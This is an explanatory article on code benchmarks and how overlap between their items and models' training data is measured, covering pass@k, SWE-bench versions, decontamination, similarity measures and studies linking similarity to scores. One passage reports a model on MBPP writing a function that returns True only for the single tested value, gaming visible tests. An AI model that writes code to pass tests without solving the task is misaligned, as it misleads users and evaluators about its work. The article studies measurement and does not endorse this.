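# Reporting novelty, overlap and contamination alongside code benchmark scores

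## Code benchmarks, training data and the overlap between them

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for measuring how well a language model writes software. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next. The model writes code for each task, and a computer runs that code against tests. The score is the share of tasks on which the code passes, and companies publish it when they release a model. Much of the code used to train models comes from the same public websites where benchmark makers find their tasks, and a score alone does not show how much the training data and the tasks overlap. Two models may therefore have the same score even though one of them partly relied on answers in its training data.

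### From code to a score

Each task in a benchmark, or item, has a description of what the code should do, a reference solution written by a person, and a set of tests. A test runs the code on an input and compares the result with the correct one. Most benchmarks hide the tests from the model so that it cannot write code that just returns the expected outputs.

Running tests replaced the older practice of comparing the model's text with the text of the reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued that text comparison fails for programs because a task has many varied correct answers, most of which look little like the reference solution. Their own model's wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than its right ones did. Grading by tests therefore doesn't use the reference solution, but it is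 usually what people search for when they want to know whether an item's answer was already in circulation.

The pass rate is the share of items for which the model's code passes all the item's tests. Since a model can write different code each time it tries, researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per item, counted the number c that passed, and computed

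$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{items}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeds, and E is the average over all items. If three attempts out of ten pass, pass@1 for that item is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The score depends heavily on k. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved 28.8 percent of one benchmark's items with a single attempt at each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. A pass rate quoted without a k is normally pass@1.

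### Short functions, contest problems and repository fixes

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval benchmark to test Codex. Each of its 164 items gives the name and inputs of a Python function with a short English description, and the model has to fill in the body. An item has 7.7 tests on average. The items vary in difficulty more than their size suggests. Codex passed with probability 0.9 on a function that adds one to every number in a list, but only 0.17 on one that sums the odd numbers in even positions.

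Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced a similar benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), the same summer in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Paid contributors with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 items, 500 of which form the test set. The median reference solution is five lines long. MBPP does not follow the hidden-test rule, since the prompt shows all three of an item's tests, and models occasionally exploit them. One item asks for a function that recognizes Woodall numbers, an integer sequence. The tests include only one Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that returns True only for 383. Such exploits were rare, but weak tests were a wider problem. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of the items, about 12 percent of the apparent solutions failed them.

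Competition problems come from programming contests, where entrants write whole programs under a time limit. The best-known early collection, APPS, has 10,000 problems, split evenly between training and testing. Most of the test problems require a program that reads input and prints output, whereas HumanEval problems require only a single function. Austin and colleagues suspected that models did badly on contest problems because the wording obscures the algorithm. If so, two problems with unrelated stories may have the same solution, and comparing their wording would miss the overlap.

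Repository fixes are much larger. A repository holds a software project's files and their history. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, users report bugs or request features in "issues". Developers submit fixes or new features as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers may merge into the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned pairs of issues and pull requests into benchmark items. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. It then ran those tests with and without each fix and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing.

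The model receives the issue text and the pre-fix repository, which averages about 438,000 lines of code, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The developer's original fix, called the "gold patch", serves as the reference solution. An item counts as resolved if the code with the model's patch passes the tests that failed before the developer's fix and the tests that passed both before and after it, which check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the items.

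Later versions keep this design and change the selection. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original items for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct fix. Three developers reviewed each item, and a serious complaint from one was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3 percent of the items. "Verified" refers only to this screening, which did not check whether an item might have appeared in a model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that the training data of models trained on internet text probably included the items.

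*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, tries to make both exposure and easy items less likely. It excludes fixes of ten lines or fewer. Of its items, 731 are public, 858 come from other public repositories and are withheld by Scale AI to check for overfitting, and 276 come from private code that the company bought from startups. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the original method beyond Python to languages such as Java, Rust and Go. Its author, Kabir, kept it small so that it would run quickly. The four versions differ most in the size of the fix.

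| Version | Items | Repositories | Size of the gold patch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | mean 32.8 lines, 1.7 files | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Verified | 500 | 12 | one or two lines in 161 items | OpenAI; Deng and colleagues |
| Pro | 1,865 | 41 | mean 107.4 lines, 4.1 files | Deng and colleagues |
| Multilingual | 300 | 42 | median 10 lines | Kabir |

Scores on all three later versions are now high. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 95.5 percent on Verified and 80.3 percent on Pro. The score tracker LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* page gives Anthropic's figure of 96.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These scores need careful interpretation even apart from exposure. OpenAI had recommended Pro to other developers, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit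 that found about 30 percent of the public items broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If 30 percent of the items are broken and a model passes 80 percent, it must pass at least a tenth of all items despite a defect or because of one, such as lax tests.

### Where training code comes from

Developers of language models collect code in bulk for training. For Codex, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. Other developers use collections that anyone can download, such as the Pile, a mixed text dataset that includes code from GitHub, and the Stack, which consists of source files under permissive licenses (those that allow almost any reuse). Training data also picks up code from ordinary web pages. Austin and colleagues did not specifically add source files to the training data of their Google models, but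 the data included 13.8 million documents from sites that mix code with text, such as tutorial and question-and-answer sites.

When a benchmark is built from repository fixes, its answers are public before the benchmark exists, because every copy of the project made after maintainers merge a fix contains that fix. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half of its items come from one project, the web framework Django. A developer can easily delete the benchmark's own files from the training data, but deleting Django is harder to justify because a model should learn from it to be useful to Python programmers.

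Contest problems spread when contestants post their solutions. Chen and colleagues found more than ten public repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a contest site that supplied part of APPS, so they wrote HumanEval by hand. Even so, they described hand-writing as "not a guarantee for problem novelty". MBPP's contributors could consult the internet as they wrote, so some of its problems may derive from pages already in the training data. Austin and colleagues add that some tasks, such as reversing a string, are so simple that they are bound to occur there in some form.

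Decontamination means removing test items, and whatever matches them, from the training data before training begins. Benchmark makers can help by placing a unique run of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), in which the company stopped reporting that score, recommends strict use of canaries and password protection. But a canary protects only copies that include it, and someone who pastes an item into a blog post will probably omit the canary.

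Searching for the items' own text has a similar weakness, because it can miss altered copies. The Stack's developers removed string matches for HumanEval and MBPP, but Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, used looser search methods and still found matches to both. One match was an MBPP reference solution about sums of squares, with its function name respelled and most of its lines commented out. An exact search for the stored text misses this copy, although a person would immediately recognize the program. Semantic duplicates, which are documents equivalent in content to a test item but different in wording or code, are even harder to catch.

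Some researchers exclude training data by its origin instead of its text. When Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model on 19,000 issues and fixes, they took these only from projects outside SWE-bench. This rule covered only the last stage of training, because they started from CodeLlama, which others had already trained. Deng and colleagues rely on licenses. The public items in SWE-bench Pro come from projects under copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes derived code to release it on the same terms, and the team expects companies to keep such code out of commercial training data. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about any given model. The filters that Chen and colleagues list for Codex cover file size, line length, the proportion of alphanumeric characters and signs of automatic generation, but not licenses.

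### Four claims that need different evidence

People who worry about all this tend to use "overlap", "contamination", "memorization" and "lack of novelty" almost interchangeably. They are separate claims.

Overlap is a relation between two datasets and does not depend on any model. To measure it, one chooses a reference corpus (the body of known code and text to compare against), uses one of several measures to score each item's similarity to the documents in the corpus, and counts the items whose best match exceeds a stated threshold. Austin and colleagues did this for MBPP. For each item, they found the training document that shared the most lines with the reference solution, excluding lines so common that they were probably Python keywords. In 32 of the 974 items (3.3 percent), more than half the lines had a match.

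A model is contaminated if its developer trained it on the test items or their equivalents, so evidence of contamination has to connect the items to that particular model's training. Riddell and colleagues could find such evidence by searching training corpora, because they studied only models whose corpora are public. If a model's training data is secret, searching the same public corpora can show only that they overlap with the benchmark, and contamination remains a suspicion.

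Memorization means that a model reproduces a stored answer instead of working one out. The evidence for it is in the output, especially in details that the task does not dictate. Contamination can raise a score without memorization. OpenAI compares this to students who get an exam's questions and answers in advance and will do better even if they have memorized nothing. Low measured overlap also does not rule out memorization. Austin and colleagues reasonably concluded from the small overlap they measured that memorization was a less likely explanation of their results, but a count of identical lines would miss an answer that the model had learned from a version with different variable names.

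An item is novel if it has no close match in a named reference corpus, under a named measure and threshold. The same item may no longer be novel with a larger corpus or a more sensitive measure.

An invented item shows how these can differ. Suppose a benchmark task is to take the list of badge numbers that a door scanner recorded in one day and return True if no badge appears twice. The reference solution is a single line, `return len(badges) == len(set(badges))`. Turning a list into a set removes repeats, so the two lengths are equal only if there were none. The item's author has left the comment `# north door scanner double-reads` above that line.

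Suppose a search of public GitHub code finds a file containing exactly this function, including the comment. The file overlaps with the benchmark, but it went online in March, and the developer of the model under test had stopped collecting data in January. The model never trained on the file, so the overlap cannot explain its score, though it may explain the scores of next year's models.

Now suppose the file dates from the previous autumn, so it did go into the training data, once, among many millions of others. The model is contaminated with respect to this item. When a tester shows it the item's first lines and asks for the rest, it writes a loop that keeps a tally of the badges seen so far, with no comment about a scanner. Nothing in its behavior indicates that it retained the file. The exposure may still have helped a little, as with OpenAI's students, but finding out would require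 comparing scores.

A third model writes the reference solution character for character, without the comment. This is almost no evidence of memorization, because a competent Python programmer would also compare the two lengths. Riddell and colleagues found a real example. One MBPP item asks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and its closest match in the Stack was a function called `is_simple`, which makes the same comparison on a graph, apparently for an unrelated project. If the model had also produced the comment about the north door, that would be strong evidence of memorization, because programming skill doesn't lead to that sentence. This would be true even if a search of the reference corpus had found nothing, and the sensible conclusion would be that the corpus lacks something the model trained on. Two programmers will often write the same single line independently, but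 hardly the same 107 lines across four files, so an identical answer is much stronger evidence on SWE-bench Pro than on MBPP.

Finally, suppose the benchmark's author wrote the item this morning and has shown it to nobody. No earlier document mentions badges and double-reading scanners in these words, so the item is novel when judged by its text. But the underlying task is an old beginner's exercise, checking a list for duplicates, and a measure that compares program structure would match it to many files.

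Whether a model that learned from those files counts as contaminated depends on how broadly one interprets "equivalents". A broad interpretation makes every easy item contaminated for every model, since learning to program largely consists of encountering such exercises, and the label then distinguishes nothing. But if the interpretation is too strict, a lightly disguised copy of a test item doesn't count. No definition settles how similar is too similar, which is one reason to publish the degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

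There are three proposals for reporting overlap alongside code benchmark scores. The first is to label each benchmark item with its similarity to known data, so that readers can see which of the passed items resemble that data. The second is for evaluators to report, next to the full score, the pass rate on the items left after removing those above a similarity threshold. The third is to publish the overlap between a benchmark and a named reference corpus as a separate figure.

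## Measuring how similar a test item is to known code

All three proposals depend on a similarity score, a number that measures how alike a benchmark item and a document are. Researchers have no standard way to compute one. Every measure in use counts some differences between two programs and ignores others.

### Shared runs of words or characters

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, words or tokens (the short pieces, such as a name or a bracket, into which software splits code). In the simplest test, a training document matches a benchmark item if the two share one long n-gram. This test is still common. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes how the developers indexed the 8-grams of 208 benchmarks and searched every training document for them. Looking up an n-gram in an index takes almost no time, and a person can check a match at a glance. But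 the report also states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

In code, renaming one variable may be enough to prevent a match. The badge-number function, `return len(badges) == len(set(badges))`, uses its variable twice. If someone renames it, the longest unchanged run is the six tokens between the two uses, so a search for matching runs of eight tokens finds nothing.

Short, common phrases cause the opposite error, false matches. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, removed every file that shared 13 tokens in a row with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 of 404,720 files, 380 of which matched the same task, a stock way of splitting a list in PHP. *CIDR* concluded that most of the removed files were not copies. In *MidTool* (2026), an n-gram tool called DeCon flagged fewer than 20 candidates in a training set, all of them generic documentation.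 Very short items are especially prone to false matches. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) notes that a 13-gram test has to compare the whole text of an item with fewer than 13 words, so a title such as "Copy an array" matches any other use of the same phrase.

Counting the shared n-grams gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams in both sets divided by the number in either:

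$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A small edit to a long text changes only a few n-grams, so near-copies score close to 1. Computing J for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so developers usually estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each n-gram into a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each n-gram in the combined set from two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the documents' smallest numbers match only if that n-gram is in both, so they match with probability J. Repeating this with about a hundred hash functions gives each document a short signature, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates J.

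A further step, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing all the signatures with one another. It cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two documents in full only if they agree on an entire band. The probability of finding a pair is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^{r})^{b}$$

With 20 bands of five numbers, the search almost always finds a pair with J = 0.8, but it finds one with J = 0.5 about 47 percent of the time and one with J = 0.3 about 5 percent of the time. Checking J exactly for the retrieved pairs removes those below the threshold but cannot recover pairs the search missed, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges of its own procedure.

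### Edit distance and syntax trees

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. Long texts need more changes than short ones, so Riddell and colleagues divided the distance by the length of both texts. In its usual form, this ratio is

$$S_{\text{text}}(a,b) = 100\left(1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}\right)$$

where d is the distance and |a| and |b| are the lengths in characters. A replaced character counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so that two texts with nothing in common score 0. Renaming `badges` to `x` in the badge-number function deletes twelve characters and adds two. The two versions have 38 and 28 characters, and the score is 100 × (1 − 14/66), or about 79. Edit distance thus still registers a resemblance that an exact search would miss, but a change with no effect on what the program does has cost 21 points.

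Students who copy code often rename the variables, so plagiarism detectors for programming courses have to match programs even when the names differ. One detector, Dolos, first parses a program into a syntax tree, which records its structure, such as a function that contains a condition, which contains a comparison. This step removes the names and the layout. Dolos then cuts the tree's sequence of elements into short runs, called k-grams, which serve as the program's fingerprints, and scores two programs by how many they share.

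Two pairs published by Riddell and colleagues show how far the text and syntax scores can differ. The first consists of MBPP's sums-of-squares solution and the commented-out copy they found in StarCoderData, the part of the Stack used to train the StarCoder models. The pair scores 91 on text because the comment marks add only a few characters. It scores 0 on syntax because a parser ignores comments and every line of the copy after the first is a comment, so Dolos compares a complete function with little more than a header.

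The second pair consists of MBPP's solution for checking whether all numbers in a list are different, `test_distinct`, and its match in StarCoderData, the graph function `is_simple` mentioned earlier. Both compare the length of their input with its length after conversion to a set. If the two are equal, `test_distinct` returns `True` and `is_simple` returns `1.0`. Otherwise they return `False` and `0.0`. Apart from these return values, the functions differ only in the names they use. They score 79 on text, mostly because the names differ, and 93 on syntax. Dolos presumably deducts seven points from the syntax score because `True` and `1.0` are different kinds of value and so appear as different elements in the tree.

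Either measure alone would have underrated one of these pairs, so Riddell and colleagues used the larger of the two scores. For a corpus program p and a reference solution p*,

$$S(p,p^{*}) = \max\left(S_{\text{text}}(p,p^{*}),\; S_{\text{syntax}}(p,p^{*})\right)$$

An average would have given the commented-out copy about 46, too low for anyone to notice it. But with the maximum, a false match on either measure produces a false match overall. If each measure wrongly matched 3 percent of unrelated pairs, with no pairs in common, the maximum would wrongly match 6 percent of them.

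Short programs easily produce false matches when compared by syntax. The solution to an MBPP item that asks for the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, scored a perfect 100 against `b << 1`, an unrelated expression that shifts a number's binary digits. Both apply one operation to a variable and a constant, and Dolos evidently does not record which operation. A function that counts the positive numbers in a list also scored 100 against one that counts numbers at or below zero. The researchers treated a score of 100 as the sign that a model had seen a solution, but acknowledged that some of these matches were false.

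Copies are harder to detect when they have been deliberately rewritten, and the length of the runs compared then matters. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) tested whether programs paraphrased by language models could be recognized as copies. Edit distance and runs of a single element consistently did poorly. Longer runs detected paraphrases from all three models tested, though they did least well on those from ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with an average detection score of 0.86 out of 1.

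### Embeddings and language-model judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows, point the same way, and 0 when they are at right angles. Unrelated programs rarely score close to 0 because they share keywords, libraries and stylistic habits. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares programs written by an AI agent with 1,350 human solutions, and also runs a check with Dolos. It matches each chunk of a program with the closest chunk in the other program and averages the cosines. Even programs for different tasks had a median score of 0.504, so the paper subtracts this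 background before interpreting the remainder.

The most flexible measure is a language model that reads both texts and decides whether they are equivalent. It can recognize equivalent texts that differ in wording, names or programming language, but its answer depends on how its instructions define "equivalent".

Both approaches gained support from an experiment showing that string matching easily misses rewritten test items. To check for contamination, OpenAI had searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the HumanEval items with new names, style and implementation but the same behavior. They then trained CodeLlama 13B, an open code model, on the rewritten items. Its pass rate on the original benchmark rose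 from 36.0 to 81.1 percent, above the 67.0 percent they list for GPT-4. Training on C translations of the items instead raised it to only 48.2 percent.

Yang and colleagues next tested whether detectors could recognize the rewritten items among 200 pairs, half true matches and half random. They scored each detector by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are true matches) and recall (the share of true matches that the detector flags). Random guessing would score 0.5.

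| Detector | Unchanged items | Rewritten in Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings from Multi-QA BERT | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Language-model judge | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros are partly due to the experiment's design. The rewriting program ran each new version through a detector, such as the n-gram test, and requested another if the detector flagged it. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can defeat string matching, but it doesn't measure how often string matching misses duplicates that arise by accident.

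Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured that rate in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for semantic duplicates in the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed ones. The best single method, GPT-4's 50-character test, removed 6.5 percent of the duplicates of Codeforces problems and 0.27 percent of the duplicates of MBPP items. A detector built for copied code removed 0.21 percent of the MBPP duplicates, and a filter based on code embeddings removed 0.20 percent. All the methods together removed 10.9 percent for Codeforces and 0.57 percent for MBPP. These figures are low partly because the team counted a training task as a duplicate even if it was a more general version of the test task, and string matching is unlikely to find such a pair.

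### Description, solution or both

Riddell and colleagues compared only solutions. They argued that a model has to produce the solution but receives the description, and that the strict grammar of code makes two programs easier to compare than two paragraphs of English. But most tasks have several correct solutions and a benchmark stores only one, so they described their counts of exposed items as minimums.

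Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) chose descriptions for that reason in *TRACER*, a detection method for code benchmarks. This works well for the datasets they searched, which consist of written tasks with answers, but it would work less well for ordinary repositories, where a file seldom includes a description of the exercise it would solve.

Reporting question matches and code matches separately avoids having to choose between them. The audit in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* found 13-gram matches for 22.83 percent of the items in one part of its benchmark. Only the code matched for 14.15 percent of the items, only the question for 6.60 percent, and both for 2.08 percent. A reader given only the total might assume that both the question and its answer had leaked for nearly a quarter of the items.

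The unit of comparison can matter even more. Suppose a reference solution has 40 distinct 2-grams and appears word for word in a file that has 1,000. Their Jaccard similarity is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which is below any reasonable threshold. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software benchmarks with whole files from StarCoder's training data, using MinHash on 2-grams with a threshold of 0.7. After manual checking, it reported duplicates for 1.8 percent of HumanEval and 0.4 percent of MBPP. Riddell and colleagues moved a window of the solution's length through the Python files one character at a time, and found perfect matches for 18.9 percent of HumanEval and 20.8 percent of MBPP in essentially the same data. False matches on syntax explain some of this gap, but a whole-file comparison is also very unlikely to detect a five-line function in a much longer file.

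Containment, the share of the item's n-grams that also occur in the document, is a remedy that takes less computation than a moving window. It would be 1 for the file in the example. However, a large file contains so many common n-grams that its containment score is high for almost any short item.

For repository fixes, the meaning of a similarity score depends on whether it compares whole files or only the changed lines. A file is nearly identical before and after a fix, so comparing whole files mostly shows whether a corpus includes the project. Finding out whether the corpus includes the fix itself requires comparing the changed lines.

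### Thresholds and human labels

The right threshold for a match differs from one measure to the next. In an example from Riddell and colleagues, an MBPP item asks whether two lists have an element in common. A near-verbatim copy gets a text score of 92, a commented-out variant 81, and an unrelated function that counts ingredients 70, so the boundary for text lies somewhere in the seventies. On syntax, an unrelated program can score 100. Yang and colleagues also needed different thresholds for two embedding models on the same HumanEval pairs, 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other.

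A sound choice of threshold requires pairs that people have labeled. Di and colleagues drew 765 pairs of benchmark and training tasks, all with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Two of the authors independently labeled each pair as functionally identical, nearly identical, sharing logic or unrelated. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

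Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two labelers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two labelers reached a kappa of 0.81 and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. They used 225 pairs to choose thresholds and kept the other 540 for the final test, because testing a threshold on the same pairs used to choose it would make it look better than it is.

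On those 540 pairs, a word-matching search scored an F1 of 0.57, a threshold on embeddings alone scored 0.58, and an adaptation of the method of Riddell and colleagues scored 0.65. All three did worse than flagging every pair, which would have scored 0.66 because the labelers had put 265 of the pairs in one of the three related categories. Similarity scores easily separate copies from random documents, but they are much less useful for pairs that already look alike.

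The language-model judge of Yang and colleagues, which had scored above 0.97 in their own test, scored 0.29 here. Every pair it flagged was a true match, but it found only 17 percent of the 265 related pairs, or about 45. The wider definition of a match explains only part of the drop. It adds 128 pairs that only share logic, but the judge also missed at least two-thirds of the 137 pairs that were identical or nearly so. The method that Di and colleagues propose scored 0.92, though it had the advantage that its instructions use the same categories as the labels.

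Their method also discards trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, which appear in so many tutorials that a match proves little. Without this step, F1 on the four-way labeling fell from 0.91 to 0.74. The step is a practical way to keep a broad definition of equivalence from making every easy item look contaminated, but it relies on another language model to decide which tasks are trivial.

Labels also show how much the error rate varies between benchmarks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, eight annotators reviewed the 6,691 pairs that MinHash had flagged and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates. They confirmed 221 of 2,175 pairs for SWE-bench, but 53 of 59 for Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. Precision on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, even a closely related one. Since the annotators saw only flagged pairs, the study does not show how many duplicates fell below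 the threshold of 0.7.

A language-model judge needs the same kind of check. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to validate a model's judgments against human ones. They cite evidence that models do poorly on tasks where people disagree, so borderline pairs deserve the most checking.

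Spiesberger and colleagues labeled 190 pairs by hand to check their judge. It accepted at least 96 percent of the exact and equivalent pairs. When the test task was a special case of the training task, it missed 30.4 percent of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates.

That last rate matters because the judge examines about a hundred candidates or more for each item, and one wrong acceptance marks the item as duplicated. If errors were independent and occurred at the full 5.5 percent, an item with no duplicates would have only a 0.35 percent chance (0.945^100) of avoiding a false mark across 100 candidates. The team had a stronger model recheck every accepted pair, which makes such errors less likely. But the published error rates are for the first judge, so it is still harder to assess how reliable a claim about a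 whole item is than a claim about one pair.

### The cost of searching

Riddell and colleagues estimated that comparing the MBPP solutions with just the Python files in StarCoderData by edit distance would take 520,000 CPU-hours, or 59 years on a single processor. Running Dolos on every file would take even longer. Judging every pair with a language model is also impractical. Di and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-5 to judge 171,654 pairs at $1,636, or about one cent each. StarCoder's training data includes 12 million Python files, so comparing each with the 500 MBPP test items would take six billion judgments and cost about $57 million at that rate.

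Researchers therefore search in two stages. A fast measure selects candidates from the whole corpus, and a slower one examines only those. For each item, Riddell and colleagues kept the 500 programs with the highest text scores and ran Dolos on them. This avoided most of the syntax matching, but they still had to run the text search on the whole corpus, which took a lot of compute.

Embeddings make the first stage need much less computation, because a program computes each document's embedding once and can then compare it quickly with any number of items. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 graphics processors. Di and colleagues sent the language model only the pairs with a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9. This left 13,489 of the 171,654 pairs and reduced the cost to $129, with no loss of accuracy on their labeled pairs.

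The second stage can't recover a duplicate that the first stage leaves out. If the first stage compares text, it may drop the renamed copies that the syntax measure is meant to catch. Suppose someone copies the badge-number function and renames `badges` to `employee_identifiers`. The syntax tree is unchanged, so Dolos would give the copy 100, but its text score is at most 62. For 95 percent of the MBPP items, the 500th candidate scored below 72, and the researchers inspected programs at that level and judged them no longer relevant. But a renamed copy that scores 62 would still be relevant, and it reaches Dolos only if fewer than 500 other snippets score higher.

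Two teams with the same corpus, embeddings and judge could also report very different overlap if one checked more candidates per test item. When Yang and colleagues searched real training sets, their judge saw only the closest document for each item. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest document was a semantic duplicate for 28.4 percent of Codeforces problems, whereas 75.9 percent had a duplicate among the closest hundred in each dataset.

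Measuring how many duplicates the first stage misses requires labels for pairs that it rejected. The pairs that Di and colleagues labeled all have a similarity above 0.5, so they include no duplicates below that level, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may underrepresent indirect duplicates. Labeling a random sample of the rejected pairs would give an estimate, but duplicates are so rare among them that the sample would have to be very large.

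## Does similarity to training data raise code scores?

Finding a duplicate of a test item in the training data shows overlap, but not that the duplicate helped the model. A model may fail an item whose answer it has seen, or pass one it would have passed anyway. To look for an effect on scores, some researchers compare a model's pass rates on items with and without close matches in the training data, and others compare its pass rates on problems published before and after its training data ends. The most direct method is to add duplicates to the training data and see whether scores change.

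### Pass rates on similar and dissimilar items

Riddell and colleagues needed models whose training data anyone could search. They also excluded models that had been further trained on instructions or human preferences, because the effect of that extra data would have been hard to isolate. Three families qualified: StarCoderBase, trained on StarCoderData, and Pythia and CodeGen-NL, both trained on the Pile. StarCoderData contained perfect matches for about a fifth of the items in each benchmark, while the Pile contained them for 12.2 percent of HumanEval but only 3.6 percent of MBPP.

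The team then ranked the items by the average score of their ten closest matches and compared pass rates in the top and bottom 10%. The table shows results for the largest model in each family, with its size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | MBPP, most similar tenth | MBPP, least similar tenth | HumanEval, most similar tenth | HumanEval, least similar tenth |
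|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 72.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% | 31.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 40.0% | 8.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | 48.0% | 6.0% | 62.5% | 0% |

All three models are far weaker than current ones, so these figures are useful for showing the pattern but not for estimating the size of the effect in current models. The pattern is consistent. The smallest StarCoderBase, with one billion parameters, passed 54 percent of the most similar MBPP items and 4 percent of the least similar, the same 50-point gap as the largest StarCoderBase.

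The figures in the HumanEval columns are much less certain than those for MBPP, because a tenth of HumanEval is only 16 items, while a tenth of MBPP's test set is 50. StarCoderBase passed 12 of the 16 most similar HumanEval items and 5 of the 16 least similar, and a single item changes either pass rate by more than six percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 50 to 90 percent for the most similar items and 14 to 56 percent for the least similar.

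A bigger problem is that the most similar items may be easier. An item has ten close matches when many programmers have written nearly the same code, and programmers write simple code most often. The MBPP items with ten or more perfect matches in StarCoderData include finding the smallest number in a list, swapping two numbers and returning the larger of two numbers. Any competent model should do well on these, whatever it trained on. Riddell and colleagues found no relation between the length of a reference solution and either the item's similarity score or the model's success, but a short solution can still be hard to find.

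Their better check for difficulty relies on the models' training data containing different MBPP items. StarCoderData contained perfect matches for 104 items and the Pile for 18, with only two items in both groups. If the 104 items were easier, CodeGen-NL should also have done better on them, even though its training data contained almost none of their solutions.

| Group of MBPP items | StarCoderBase 15.5B | CodeGen-NL 16B |
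|---|---|---|
| 104 with a match in StarCoderData | 71.2% | 11.5% |
| The other 396 | 33.8% | 21.7% |
| 18 with a match in the Pile | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| The other 482 | 41.1% | 18.5% |

CodeGen-NL did worse on the 104 items than on the rest, so they were apparently harder, if anything. It is a weak model that passes mostly easy items, so it would have done better on the 104 if they had been easy. StarCoderBase did more than twice as well on the same items as on the others. This is the best evidence in the study that exposure itself raised the score.

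The reverse comparison is less clear. CodeGen-NL did much better on the 18 items with a match in the Pile than on the rest, but StarCoderBase also did somewhat better on them, so they may have been easier too. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase did slightly worse on them (33.3 against 37.3 percent), a gap of about one item out of 18.

The check does not work on HumanEval. Of the 31 items with a match in StarCoderData, 16 also had one in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL had seen about half of the items that were supposed to be new to it. It passed 48.4 percent of the 31 items and 6.8 percent of the rest, a difference that could come from exposure, easier items or both. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between similarity and performance is independent of difficulty, but only their MBPP results support this.

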